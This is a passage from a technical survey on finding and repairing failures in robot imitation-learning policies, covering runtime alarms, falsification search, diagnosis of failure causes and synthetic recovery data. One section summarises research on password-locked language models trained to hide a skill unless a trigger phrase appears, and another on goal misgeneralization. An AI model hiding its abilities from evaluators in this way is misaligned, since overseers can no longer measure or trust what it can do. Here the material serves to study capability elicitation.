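One method uses disagreement to choose where to collect demonstrations. After each round of training, it scores a pool of possible starting scenes and favours tasks with high average disagreement. An expert then demonstrates the chosen task from its most uncertain scene. With 150 demonstrations on a real robot arm, the average success rate over three tasks was 47%. Three other ways of choosing, one of them random, reached between 22% and 39% with the same number of demonstrations. The method also beat random choice in simulation for every policy tested.

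The comparison includes the untargeted control that RoboART's lacks, but the demonstrations again came from an expert rather than a generator. Most of the tasks were also new to the policy, and finding which of ten tasks a policy has hardly learned is easier than finding a small gap in a task it does well.

### Alarms during a run

The same score can also serve as an alarm while the policy is running. This helps with repair because the alarm marks when something may have gone wrong, so it can catch mid-run deviations that a check of the first frame would miss.

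Most such alarms get their threshold from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a few successful runs. With 19 successful runs, for example, the method can take the highest score from each and set the threshold at the second-highest of these. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/20, or 10%. With only ten successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1/11, about 9%.

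The guarantee requires the calibration samples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information (*Rewind-IL*, 2026). *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the small-sample correction that the strict version requires, so it treats its error rate as approximate. A more serious problem is that new lighting or new objects break exchangeability, and alarms are most useful in those conditions. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

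False alarms are common when the score measures only novelty. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FIPER, a detector that combines two scores. The first is the error of a small network trained to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations. This error is large on unfamiliar observations because the small network wasn't trained on them. The second score measures how scattered the policy's proposed actions are. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores stay high over a short period. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) has the same aim but passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards the harmless ones.

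Requiring two signals reduces false alarms, but it also means FIPER can miss failures that one signal alone would catch. It raises no alarm if the policy is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene, or if the policy is visibly uncertain in a scene that looks normal.

The 2026 study of flow-based policies compared disagreement with several other scores, including FIPER's two scores taken separately. The tests covered a simple pushing task, simulated household tasks with altered layouts and camera angles, and a real robot arm working among unfamiliar objects. Thresholds came from 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on the real arm. Disagreement reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, eight percentage points above the next best method, a novelty detector called logpZO. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that don't, so guessing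 gives 50%.

Most of disagreement's advantage came from fewer false alarms. It flagged 19% of the successful runs, while logpZO flagged 42%. If these figures cover the same runs as the balanced accuracies, disagreement caught about 63% of the failures and logpZO about 70%. In that case logpZO, the novelty detector, would be the better choice for someone who wants to miss as few failures as possible and has time to check many false alarms.

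Suppose a strong policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. At the rates above, disagreement would catch about 32 of the failures and raise about 180 false alarms, so only about one in seven of the alarms to check would be genuine. Using four copies of the policy instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the real arm from 73% to 78%, but the policy then took about 2.5 times as long to choose its actions as it does with no detector.

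### Searching with an optimiser or an opponent

With a simulator, an engineer can look for failures actively. The usual name for this is falsification. The engineer describes a scene by a set of adjustable values x, such as a pedestrian's speed and the position of a parked van, and defines a score J(x), such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian during the run. An optimiser then looks for

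$$x^*=\arg\min_{x\in X}J(x),$$

where X is the set of permitted scenes and J(x) = 0 means a collision.

The search starts with a few random scenes. If the car clears the pedestrian by 4 metres in one scene and 1.5 metres in another, the optimiser tries more scenes like the second. This can be far quicker than random testing, which needs an average of 100,000 runs to find a failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 permitted scenes. But the method depends on near misses. If the policy performs perfectly right up to the edge of the hole, the optimiser can't use the scores to locate it and does little better than chance.

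An engineer can also find failures by training a second policy, an opponent, that acts throughout the run instead of only setting the starting scene. The opponent earns a reward whenever the first policy fails. The policy under test doesn't change during this training, so the opponent can keep exploiting the same weakness until it succeeds reliably. In Go, researchers call this method victim-play, and it has exposed both the cyclic weakness and a later one known as the gift attack.

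The search may find failures that are not competence holes. If the permitted scenes include a pedestrian stepping out two metres in front of a car at 50 km/h, the optimiser will quickly find that collision. The car covers the distance in about a seventh of a second, so no driver could avoid the collision. The search can exclude such cases by counting a scene only if the policy fails and a reference planner, starting from the same state, does not. The limits on X must also keep the scenes realistic. A failure may also come from an error in the simulator.

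Gupta and colleagues point out that although falsification ties each failure to the variables the engineer chose to control, a person still has to go through the results to see what the failures have in common. Their sorting method could in principle do this instead, and the falsification search would supply failures that would take too long to collect from an ordinary log.

### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking failures

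Several of these methods use unfamiliarity as a sign of failure, which is unreliable because a policy can succeed in unfamiliar states and fail in familiar ones. In the RoboART trials, a person standing closer to the table than anyone had during training barely changed one policy's success rate, while changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut that rate from about 65% to about 10%. An engineer might have expected the opposite, because the training data included objects in many positions. RoboART ranked the two changes correctly because it measures distance in the policy's own embedding.

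Failures in familiar-looking scenes are harder to find. Gupta and colleagues also applied their method to 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses, and used the resulting failure types to warn of crashes in 200 other recordings. For comparison, a model asked to look for anything abnormal in the scene gave a warning before only 7% of the crashes and in 9% of the safe recordings, so it was no better than guessing. A model given the list of failure types warned of 71% of the crashes, but also raised false alarms in 28% of the safe recordings.

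People were driving these cars, so the crashes are not failures of a learned policy, but the explanation probably still applies. The most common type was a rear-end collision after following too closely, and the seconds before one look like ordinary traffic. Disagreement between copies of a policy can miss failures in a similar way, because a scene can look simple and still be difficult. Römer and colleagues give the example of complicated physical contact, where the first image doesn't show how an object will behave once the gripper touches it.

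Such a hole shows up only in runs of the policy, whether logged, simulated or played against an opponent. Each of these sources misses some failures. A log contains only failures that have already happened, and a search in a simulator covers only what the simulator can represent. For a physical robot that seldom fails, it is probably most practical to rank candidate states using the scores that are easy to compute, run most of the trials on the highest-ranked states, and keep some trials for states that look ordinary.

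## Telling missing competence from other causes of failure

To decide what data to generate, we need to know why a policy fails, not just where. Suppose a robot arm keeps missing a bowl and moving on to the plate without it. The bowl may be outside the camera's view. The policy may have learned to move to the plate whether or not the arm is holding the bowl. It may be able to grasp again but do so only when the instruction has its usual wording, or its network may keep too little history to detect that a grasp has just failed. The real gripper may close more slowly than the simulated one, or the policy may never have learned to try again after a miss.

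These cases all look the same from outside and can all meet the four conditions for a competence hole, but the skill itself is missing only in the last one. For example, if the camera can't see whether the gripper is holding the bowl, successful and failed grasps look identical to the policy. Demonstrations of a second grasp could then make the policy worse by teaching it to let go of bowls it has already picked up.

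### Which step failed

When a long task fails, an engineer first has to find the step that went wrong. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that drives around simulated kitchens. A language model plans the task and issues short instructions, and a vision-language-action model carries them out. The vision-language-action model succeeded in 80% of single-skill tasks, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 runs across 20 longer tasks. Task length explains only part of the gap, because if every subtask had an independent 80% chance of success, the average over these tasks would be 41%.

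For each of the 81 failed runs, reviewers looked for the earliest error that the robot never corrected and that kept it from finishing. For example, if the arm never picked up an object, the run counted as a grasping failure, even though the robot also failed to place the object. An AI coding agent suggested labels, and people checked them against the video and the simulator's records. In a sample of 30 runs, three reviewers agreed unanimously on 26. Of the 81 failures, 17 were in planning, 21 were in navigation or where the robot parked its base, and 43 were in manipulation.

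In *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, Mind2Act World, has 30 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. They diagnosed every failure of three systems: G0.5, a vision-language-action model; InternW0, which combines action with a predictive model of the world; and GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that moves the arms through software tools. Automatic rules labelled the failures that could be diagnosed from the simulator's records. A language model judged the rest, and people decided the cases where its judgment was uncertain.

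| System | Failed runs | Perception or reasoning | Physical execution | Checking and using outcomes | Stalled, out of budget or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0.5 | 8,470 of 9,000 | 27.7% | 41.4% | 6.1% | 24.8% |
| InternW0 | 8,220 of 9,000 | 32.8% | 37.2% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 589 of 900 | 30.4% | 55.3% | 7.1% | 7.2% |

The labelling method can change the diagnosis. Among the G0.5 failures that the rules could classify alone, 44.9% were errors of perception or reasoning and 31.8% were errors of execution. In the full set, execution errors were more common. Huang and colleagues explain that a misremembered object shows up clearly in the simulator's records, while a motor fault is harder to detect. An engineer who relied only on the rules would probably have worked on memory first, even though grasping was the larger problem.

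Single-task results are more useful for deciding where to start new demonstrations. In a bridge-building task, G0.5 failed to grasp any piece in 202 of 300 runs. In a task that involves restoring a drawing on a whiteboard, 299 of 300 runs ended before the robot lifted the board off its stand. Full-length demonstrations would mostly cover stages that the policy almost never reaches, so Huang and colleagues recommend starting demonstrations from the states where runs stop, or from slightly altered versions of those states. They have not yet tested this.

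These labels identify the failed step but not the cause, and Huang and colleagues stress that their classification is not a causal test. A failed grasp could still have any of the possible causes of the missed bowl.

### Missing information and unsuitable networks

The direct way to test whether a policy fails for lack of information is to supply the information, for instance by adding a camera or stating an object's position in the instruction. If the policy then succeeds, it already had the skill. Huang and colleagues plan a similar test in which an oracle (a program with access to the correct answer) supplies whatever the system should have remembered. Another oracle will carry out the physical operations, and any failures that remain when both are used should come from combining memory with physical action.

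Wang and colleagues ran a similar test by letting the planner search its earlier camera images. Successes rose from 25 to 29 out of 100 runs. Seven runs that had failed now succeeded and three that had succeeded now failed, a difference that could easily be chance. So there is little evidence that lack of access to past images was the main obstacle.

Even when an expert succeeds at a task, a policy may fail at it because it lacks information the expert had. In Mind2Act World, a scripted controller completes every task at every difficulty level, but it can read the simulator's hidden state. Its success shows that the robot is physically capable of the tasks, but not whether a policy could do them from camera images.

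Sometimes a policy receives the information it needs, but its network cannot retain it. In one Mind2Act World task, covers swap places while one of them hides a workpiece, as in a shell game. A policy that sees only the last few frames cannot work out where the workpiece went, however many demonstrations it trains on. No system completed this task in any run, including GPT-6 Astra, which can retrieve earlier images, so short memory may not be the only obstacle.

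To test the architecture explanation, an engineer can train a different kind of network on the same data and check whether each network fits the training examples of the failing case. If only the new network fits them, and it also succeeds in operation, the architecture is the likely cause. Huang and colleagues suggest testing policies with added memory for this reason. In Go, researchers trained a vision transformer to test whether the usual network design caused the cyclic weakness.

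### Errors in the simulator or controller

An engineer can check the simulator without running the policy, by replaying the commands from a failed real run in simulation, starting from the same scene. If the cup slips in reality but stays in the simulated gripper, the simulator models the contact incorrectly, and more data from it would repeat the error. Fail2Progress, a method for learning from robot failures, also recreates failures in simulation, but uses them to produce training data.

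The equivalent test for the controller is to have an expert operate the robot through the same interface as the policy. Mind2Act World shows why the interface has to be the same. GPT-6 Astra can only request target poses for the grippers, which a motion planner tries to reach. It gave up in 459 of its 589 failed runs, often after the planner had rejected its requests. The scripted controller's success doesn't show that anyone could finish these tasks with those tools. However, the tools can't be the whole problem, because two other language models succeeded less than a fifth as often with the same tools. Huang and colleagues plan to run a scripted expert through each interface.

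### The wrong goal

A policy can also keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

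Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. To find out whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right, they made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

The general test is therefore to build a situation in which the intended goal and the suspected one call for different actions. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal version, which compares two explanations of a run τ. One is that the policy is pursuing some goal R, which gives the run the probability

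$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where η(R) is the prior probability of each goal. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is the corresponding average over policies that follow fixed rules without optimising anything. If the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$, the policy is probably acting capably towards the wrong goal.

In a small grid world, the method put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 0.9999 for a policy that went to where the target used to be, and at only 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. In larger environments the sums soon become impossible to compute, so in practice the evidence has to come from experiments like the one with the moved coin.

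More data can fix this kind of failure if it separates the two goals. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and went to the end, and larger shares helped further. A simulator generated all the levels, so this is an early success for targeted synthetic data, although the agent already knew how to move around the levels.

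Later work supports both parts of the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and finds that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level can collect it wherever it appears. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right, and the agent still learned the wrong goal, so a lot of ordinary data does not solve the problem. The paper reports that a second agent, which continued learning without reward on levels with moved coins, did generalise to the right goal.

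The amount of variety needed in training depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position over a wider area around the corner, but the mouse kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

### A skill that the policy does not use

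A language model may have learned a skill but not use it for a particular prompt. An elicitation test checks for this by changing the prompt or briefly training the model on a few demonstrations. If performance returns, the demonstrations probably did not teach the skill from scratch.

Such a test is hard to judge without knowing what the model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) solves this by training a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. The training data pairs prompts that have the password at the beginning and end with answers from a strong model, and other prompts with answers from a weak one. The default password is "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the examples with weak answers, 80% contain a wrong password, so that the model learns to respond only to the right one.

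The experimenters know the model has the skill, so they can measure how much of it a tester recovers without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover it. The choice of password made very little difference to the locked models or to the results after elicitation.

This supports using a small number of demonstrations as a test, but a deliberately locked skill may be easier to recover than one a model neglects for other reasons. No fixed number of demonstrations separates elicitation from teaching. A useful control is to give the same demonstrations to a model that never had the skill. If that model improves just as much, the demonstrations are teaching the skill.

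Researchers can run a similar test on a robot by leaving the policy unchanged and improving the conditions in which it acts. Wang and colleagues gave their kitchen robot's planner a worked example of each task, then the searchable memory, then a tool that checks whether the target is within reach and moves the base if necessary. Success rose from 19 to 40 runs out of 100 without retraining. The vision-language-action model often did its part once it had the right instruction and the robot was in a suitable position, so many of the original failures did not come from a lack of skill in that model.

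### A skill that the policy never learned

After ruling out the other explanations, the engineer should test the skill alone, with the target in view, a familiar instruction and a good starting position. If the policy still fails, it probably lacks the skill. The engineer can then find out whether data can supply it by training the policy on increasing amounts of data for that skill and testing it in scenes that were not in the training set.

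Cloth folding in Mind2Act World shows why counting training examples is not enough. X-VLA, another of the policies tested, succeeded in 97 of 100 runs at the easy level and 94 of 100 at the hard level, but in only 1 of 100 at the medium level. The medium level requires a diagonal fold, while the others use different shapes. This is a very clear competence hole, yet the diagonal fold was not rare in the training data, which had 50 demonstrations for each level.

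Fifty demonstrations may be too few for a harder fold. If success on new cloths climbed as the number of diagonal-fold demonstrations rose from 50 to 100 and then 200, that would be good evidence the policy had lacked training. If success stayed near 1%, the engineer would have to reconsider the other causes before generating more demonstrations.

### What remains after a repair

Fixing one cause can expose another later in the task. Wang and colleagues' last addition to their robot, a tool for correcting the gripper's position, raised success from 40 to 47 runs. The tool does part of the policy's job, so this gain is weaker evidence that the policy had an unused skill. In scenes they had not used during development, the complete system succeeded in 49 of 100 runs, compared with 18 for the original.

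| Outcome, out of 100 runs | Original system | Complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 19 | 47 |
| Planning failure | 17 | 1 |
| Navigation or base-position failure | 21 | 5 |
| Manipulation failure | 43 | 47 |

Manipulation failures increased even though the robot now had help with manipulation. Both systems started from the same 100 scenes, so their outcomes can be compared scene by scene. Of the 47 runs that now failed at manipulation, 34 had also failed at manipulation before, 12 had failed at planning or navigation and now got far enough to fail at manipulation, and one had succeeded. In all, two of the original 19 successes became failures.

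The share of runs that get past a step, among those that reach it, is a better measure than the number of failures. Huang and colleagues plan to report this share. Failure counts alone might lead an engineer to conclude that the robot had become worse at handling objects, and Wang and colleagues say their counts cannot show whether the underlying rate of manipulation failures changed. Engineers therefore have to repeat the diagnosis after each repair, before generating data for the next one.

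| Cause | Test | Can more data for those states help? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy cannot observe what it needs | Supply the missing information and repeat the run | Not until the policy receives that information |
| It has the skill but pursues the wrong goal | Create a situation in which the two goals call for different actions | Yes, if the examples separate the two goals |
| It has the skill but does not use it in this context | Change the prompt or starting conditions, or train on a few demonstrations | Yes, but a few examples or a better prompt may be enough |
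| Its architecture cannot represent the solution | Train a different network on the same data, and check whether the original can fit its training examples | Not with the same network |
| The simulator or controller differs from the real system | Replay the same commands in both, and have an expert use the policy's interface | Only after correcting the difference, or with data from the real system |
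| It never learned the skill | Test the skill alone, then train on increasing amounts of data and test on new cases | Yes, if success on new cases rises with the amount of data |

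## Making recovery data by perturbing demonstrations

If a policy never learned to correct its own deviations, an engineer can often make the missing examples from demonstrations that already exist. Small errors take the policy to states near the demonstrated path, so most of the states to cover are close to states already in the data. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a state from a demonstration.
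2. Displace it, for example by moving the gripper a few centimetres away from the bowl.
3. Obtain a correct action for the displaced state.
4. Check that the action leads back to the path, or that the task still succeeds.
5. Keep the example if it passes, and otherwise discard it.

The third step is usually the hardest, because the demonstrator never visited the displaced state and so left no action for it.

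### A displaced state in two dimensions

Suppose a small cart follows a straight path down a corridor at 10 cm per step. Its position in centimetres is (x, y), and the path runs along y = 0. One recorded example pairs the position (100, 0) with the movement (10, 0).

An engineer displaces the cart 6 cm sideways, to (100, 6). Copying the recorded movement as the label would teach the cart to stay 6 cm off the path. A better label directs the cart to (130, 0), the point the demonstration reaches three steps later. The cart has to cover (30, −6) in three steps, so the corrective label is (10, −2).

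Aiming three steps ahead keeps the correction similar to ordinary driving. The label (10, −2) turns the cart by about 11 degrees and barely changes its speed. Returning in a single step would require the movement (10, −6), a 31-degree turn at 17% above the recorded speed.

If the cart applies this rule at every step, it removes a third of its deviation each time. Suppose that its imperfect steering also pushes it 1 cm sideways per step. Its deviation d then follows

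$$d_{t+1}=\tfrac{2}{3}\,d_t+1,$$

which settles at 3 cm. A cart that always repeats (10, 0) with the same steering error is 20 cm off after 20 steps.

The label still needs checking. The straight line from (100, 6) to (130, 0) passes through (115, 3), so if a post stands there, the example trains the cart to hit it. A cart that steers by camera also needs a picture taken from (100, 6), because the recorded picture shows the view from the path. A simulator can render the new picture, but for a real robot someone has to record it or generate it with a model.

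### Adding noise while the expert acts

With noise injection, the expert supplies the corrective labels during recording. Software adds a small amount of random noise to each of the expert's commands, and the expert reacts to the resulting state. The dataset stores the command the expert intended, without the noise.

In the corridor, the expert at (100, 0) intends the command (10, 0), but noise changes it to (10, 6), and the cart arrives at (110, 6). The dataset pairs (100, 0) with the intended command (10, 0), and (110, 6) with whatever the expert intends there, perhaps (10, −2). Storing the executed command (10, 6) instead would give the learner an example of swerving for no reason.

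Zhang and colleagues compared executed and intended commands as labels on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. Their strongest noise changed each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The cloned policy failed badly when it was trained on the executed commands, but the noise improved it when it was trained on the intended ones.

They also show why some recordings should have no noise. In a system where the next state is $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ and the expert's command is $u_t=-x_t$, the expert reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, the next state is the noise itself. In many dimensions, random noise nearly always has about the same length, so the noisy runs surround zero without coming close to it. A policy can therefore match every noisy example and still be wrong at zero, where the expert spends almost all its time. A single noise-free run reaches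 zero, so it is enough to expose the mistake.

Their procedure therefore mixes clean and noisy runs, and their guarantee applies to an even mixture. It relates two errors. The first, $J_{\text{demo}}$, is the policy's expected total squared error in matching the expert's commands on the mixed data. The second, $J_{\text{run}}$, measures how far the policy's own run strays from the expert's. It adds up the squared differences in state and command, counting each step as at most 1. For runs of T steps and noise of size σ,

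$$J_{\text{run}} \;\le\; C\cdot\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\cdot J_{\text{demo}},$$

where C depends on the system and the policies but not on T. Stronger noise improves the bound, as long as σ stays below a threshold that depends on how smooth the system and the policies are. $J_{\text{demo}}$ is itself a sum over steps, so with a constant error per step the bound grows with T². That is still far better than the exponential growth which, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid on unstable systems from clean expert data alone.

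The proof works because the policy's mistakes and the noise both enter the system through the commands. If the system amplifies sideways pushes and damps forward ones, the policy's errors grow mostly sideways, and the noisy runs spread the same way. The data is therefore densest in the directions where corrections matter most, and the engineer doesn't need to know those directions in advance.

The guarantee assumes that the expert can stabilise the system and that the system's response and both policies are smooth. Grasping fits the smoothness assumption poorly, because lowering the gripper slightly can make the force it exerts on the bowl jump from zero. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise in all directions may be undesirable for very dexterous robots.

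### Comparisons with DAgger and DART

Like Zhang and colleagues' procedure, DART (2017) adds noise to the expert's commands, but it re-estimates the shape of the noise from the current policy's errors. It needs several rounds of training and data collection, as DAgger does. Noise injection with a fixed σ needs only one round and never runs the learned policy.

Zhang and colleagues compared all three on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot that can fall over. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, so all the data was machine-made. Each recorded run lasted up to 300 steps. For noise injection, half of the runs were recorded without noise. DAgger and DART had the same total number of runs, split over five rounds. Zhang and colleagues trained five policies per setting and scored them on 100 new runs.

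On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise clearly outperformed plain cloning and roughly matched DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than either. DAgger did worse because its early policies produced poor runs, and DART sometimes shaped its noise too aggressively. The Humanoid comparison is less certain because the plotted curves have no error bars.

The equal number of runs is a good control because it rules out extra recordings as the source of the gain over plain cloning on HalfCheetah. But the score was the total reward in ordinary runs, so the experiments don't measure recovery from a given displacement.

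*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* found more mixed results in a simulated assembly task, where an arm picks up a table leg, inserts it into a table top and screws it in. The study varied the noise strength by a factor of 16 and the share of clean runs from 60% to 90%. Some moderate settings raised the success rate, both for policies that observed the scene after every action and for policies that carried out eight or more actions between observations. Poorly chosen settings lowered it, even without extreme noise. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 5 mm per command, while the commands moved the arm by up to about 25 mm.

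This is not a direct test of the theorem, which requires the expert's action to depend only on the current state. The scripted expert also used hidden memory, for example when it waited for a preset number of steps.

The policy also predicted 15 actions at a time, which causes a separate problem with the labels. In the corridor, a two-action label for the position (100, 0) would be (10, 0) followed by (10, −2). The second movement corrects a random push that happened during recording, which the policy cannot predict from the position (100, 0). Over many recordings, such corrections point in all directions, which makes the later actions in each sequence harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem for policies that predict long sequences.

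For many current robot policies, then, noise injection is a technique to tune on each task, and the theorem doesn't supply the right setting.

### Choosing the size of the displacement

If the displacements are too small, the examples don't reach the states where the policy ends up, and if they are too large, the training data covers states the policy never visits. The cart with the corrective rule settles 3 cm off its path, so examples that start 30 cm away are of little use.

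*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (September 2026) estimates how large the perturbations should be from the policy's errors. It builds on HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert decides when to take over from the policy and hand back control. The method treats the recorded corrections as new demonstrations and displaces the states along them.

To find the shape of the displacements, the method compares the policy's predicted actions with the expert's at points along a recorded correction. It then computes the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of the errors, which describes how large they are in each direction and how errors in different directions vary together.

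Finding the overall size is harder. Running the policy alone in a simulator and measuring how far it drifts from the recorded path can mislead, because the policy may pass an obstacle on the left where the expert passed on the right. The two paths would then be far apart even though the policy made no error. The method instead runs a blend of the policy's actions and the recorded ones. It adds some noise to a recorded action and lets the policy, which generates actions by removing noise, turn the result back into a usable action. More noise gives the policy more influence.

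The robot settles farther from the recorded path as the policy's share s of the control increases. The method tries 13 blends, discards runs that diverge, and fits the curve

$$x(s)=\frac{W s}{s+\kappa(1-s)}.$$

Here x is the distance at which the robot settles, and κ is the strength of the pull towards the recording relative to the policy's pull. At s = 1 the policy has full control, so W estimates how far off the robot would settle under the policy alone. For example, with W = 6 cm and κ = 2, an equal blend settles at 2 cm.

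The displacements then have the covariance

$$\Sigma=\frac{\|W\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma.$$

This keeps the shape of the errors and sets their total variance to $\|W\|^2$. If W is 6 cm and the sideways errors have three times the variance of the forward ones, the sideways displacements have a variance of 27 cm² and the forward ones 9 cm², which gives standard deviations of about 5.2 cm and 3 cm.

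Each displaced state gets a label much like the cart's. The method finds the nearest suitable point on the recorded correction, picks a target a few steps further on, and uses a simple controller to steer towards it. The controller cannot accelerate faster than the robot did in the demonstrations.

The main test used a simulated three-link arm that had to reach a target among obstacles in a plane. The initial policy was trained on 500 demonstrations, and a planning program replaced the human expert. Each policy attempted 100 scenes three times, and most results are averages over five repetitions of the whole process. The table gives sizes as multiples of the robot's typical movement per step.

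| Training data | Success after round 1 | Success after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 68.0% | no further rounds |
| Corrections without displacements | 79.9% | 87.3% |
| Fixed displacements, size 4 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| Fixed displacements, size 8 | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| Fixed displacements, size 16 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Displacements sized from the policy's error | 82.0% | 89.3% |

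Adding calibrated displacements to the same corrections improved results by an average of 2.8 percentage points over the five rounds. All the policies started from the same checkpoint and trained for the same number of steps, so longer training cannot explain the gain. The calibrated displacements only matched the best fixed size, but they can be used without first trying several sizes.

The best fixed size shrank from between 8 and 16 in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth, presumably because a better policy makes smaller errors. The calibrated size was about 4 or 5, and W changed little between rounds. The calibrated size was therefore a good compromise for this task, but it doesn't seem to have followed the policy's improvement closely.

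A second test, with a simulated industrial arm reaching for a lever in a cramped engine room, is less convincing. After one round, the success rate was 68.8% with calibrated displacements and 57.4% without. After two rounds, it was 63.4% and 58.1%. With only three repetitions and standard errors of 4 to 6 points, neither difference is conclusive. The training examples also changed the arm's recorded joint positions but kept the original camera image, so the image no longer matched the joint positions.

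### Other sources of the correct action

A controller that steers back to the path is enough when the robot only has to move through free space. After a failed grasp or a knocked-over cup, getting back may involve touching objects, so the correct action has to come from a source that can handle contact.

#### The policy's own successful attempts

Xue and colleagues take the actions from the policy itself. When the arm moves slowly with its gripper engaged, which usually means that it is handling an object, they use the policy to generate several candidate runs from that state. A learned coverage function C then scores how well the demonstrations support each state and action.

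The first part of a candidate should be unfamiliar, so its score is the negative of the average coverage there. The rest of the run should return to familiar behaviour, so its score is the average coverage itself:

$$J_{\text{dev}}=-\overline{C}_{\text{first part}},\qquad J_{\text{rec}}=\overline{C}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The method keeps the candidate with the highest value of $\min(J_{\text{dev}},J_{\text{rec}})$, provided it also passes a validity check. The minimum is meant to reject runs that do well on only one score. This works only if the scores have comparable scales. For example, if coverage were always positive, $J_{\text{dev}}$ would always be the smaller score and the recovery score would have no effect.

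These actions are realistic because the robot's own policy produced them. But like Peng and colleagues' practice after failed grasps, the method works only if the policy sometimes recovers, so it cannot supply data for states where the policy never does, which is where data is most needed. If the policy recovers in 5% of attempts, ten candidates have about a 40% chance of including at least one recovery.

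#### Search in a physics simulator

*Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to search for recoveries, so its examples don't depend on the policy's current skill. The system, PGDG, starts from a single demonstration of a two-armed task such as turning a box. It makes copies of the demonstration with the box in different positions. It then describes each arm motion by a small set of control points, changes these points at random, and simulates the whole task. It keeps only the runs that complete the task.

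Many successful runs are of little use because they hardly differ from the demonstration. PGDG therefore measures the distance between each simulated state s and the nearest state in the demonstration,

$$d(s)=\min_j\|\psi(s)-\psi(s^E_j)\|,$$

where $s^E_j$ is a demonstrated state and ψ picks out the quantities that matter for the task. It finds the largest distance in each successful run and uses a low and a high quantile of these values as the edges of a band. Runs score best if they spend their time inside the band. Suppose that the band reaches from 2 to 6 cm. A run that never strays more than 0.5 cm scores poorly because it is almost a copy, and one that spends a long time 9 cm away scores poorly because few successful runs go that far.

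PGDG then removes runs that resemble each other and concentrates the next round of sampling on motions like those that remain. Finally, it searches briefly for better actions from a few risky states, again checking that the whole task succeeds.

PGDG generates data without using the policy that will learn from it. This takes fewer resources and lets several policies use the same dataset. However, the displacements are spread around the demonstration rather than targeted at any particular policy's mistakes. If a policy tends to tilt the box in one direction, PGDG cannot add extra examples for that direction.

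#### A planner that starts from modelled failures

In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from observed failures. They run policies 100 times and divide each task into stages, such as grasping and placing. When a stage fails, they measure the position and rotation errors at the moment the gripper closes or opens. They then fit a probability distribution to each component of the error at each stage.

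To make a new example, they draw an error from these distributions and displace the object or gripper by that amount. They then let the simulated physics run, so the resulting state is physically possible even if the displacement was artificial. A cup placed off-centre, for example, may wobble or fall. A motion planner with access to the simulator produces a short correction that ends when the stage reaches its goal. On the physical robot, people recorded the corrections by operating the arms, so only the simulated results are evidence about synthetic data.

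Each component of the error has its own distribution, so the samples may miss correlations between components. If the gripper tends to be rotated only when it is also too far left, independent draws will produce many combinations that never occur and too few of those that do.

#### Scripts and people

A scripted expert can also take over from the policy. In the assembly task from *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, a person watched failed runs and marked the first step that led to each failure. The simulator went back to that step, and the script completed the task from there. Each of three rounds added 40 such corrections.

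The corrections mainly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions. But when the script had hidden pauses and repeated movements, the policy still got stuck aligning the leg over and over. If a policy receives only two recent frames, its input doesn't show how long it has been pausing, and corrections from the same script contain the same ambiguity. Recovery data can therefore reproduce faults in whatever generated it.

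Human recovery data, such as the recordings in *RaC*, is still the natural point of comparison for all these methods, because a person can respond sensibly to situations that a script's author never considered.

### Filters for bad recoveries

| Method | How it reaches unfamiliar states | Source of the action | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
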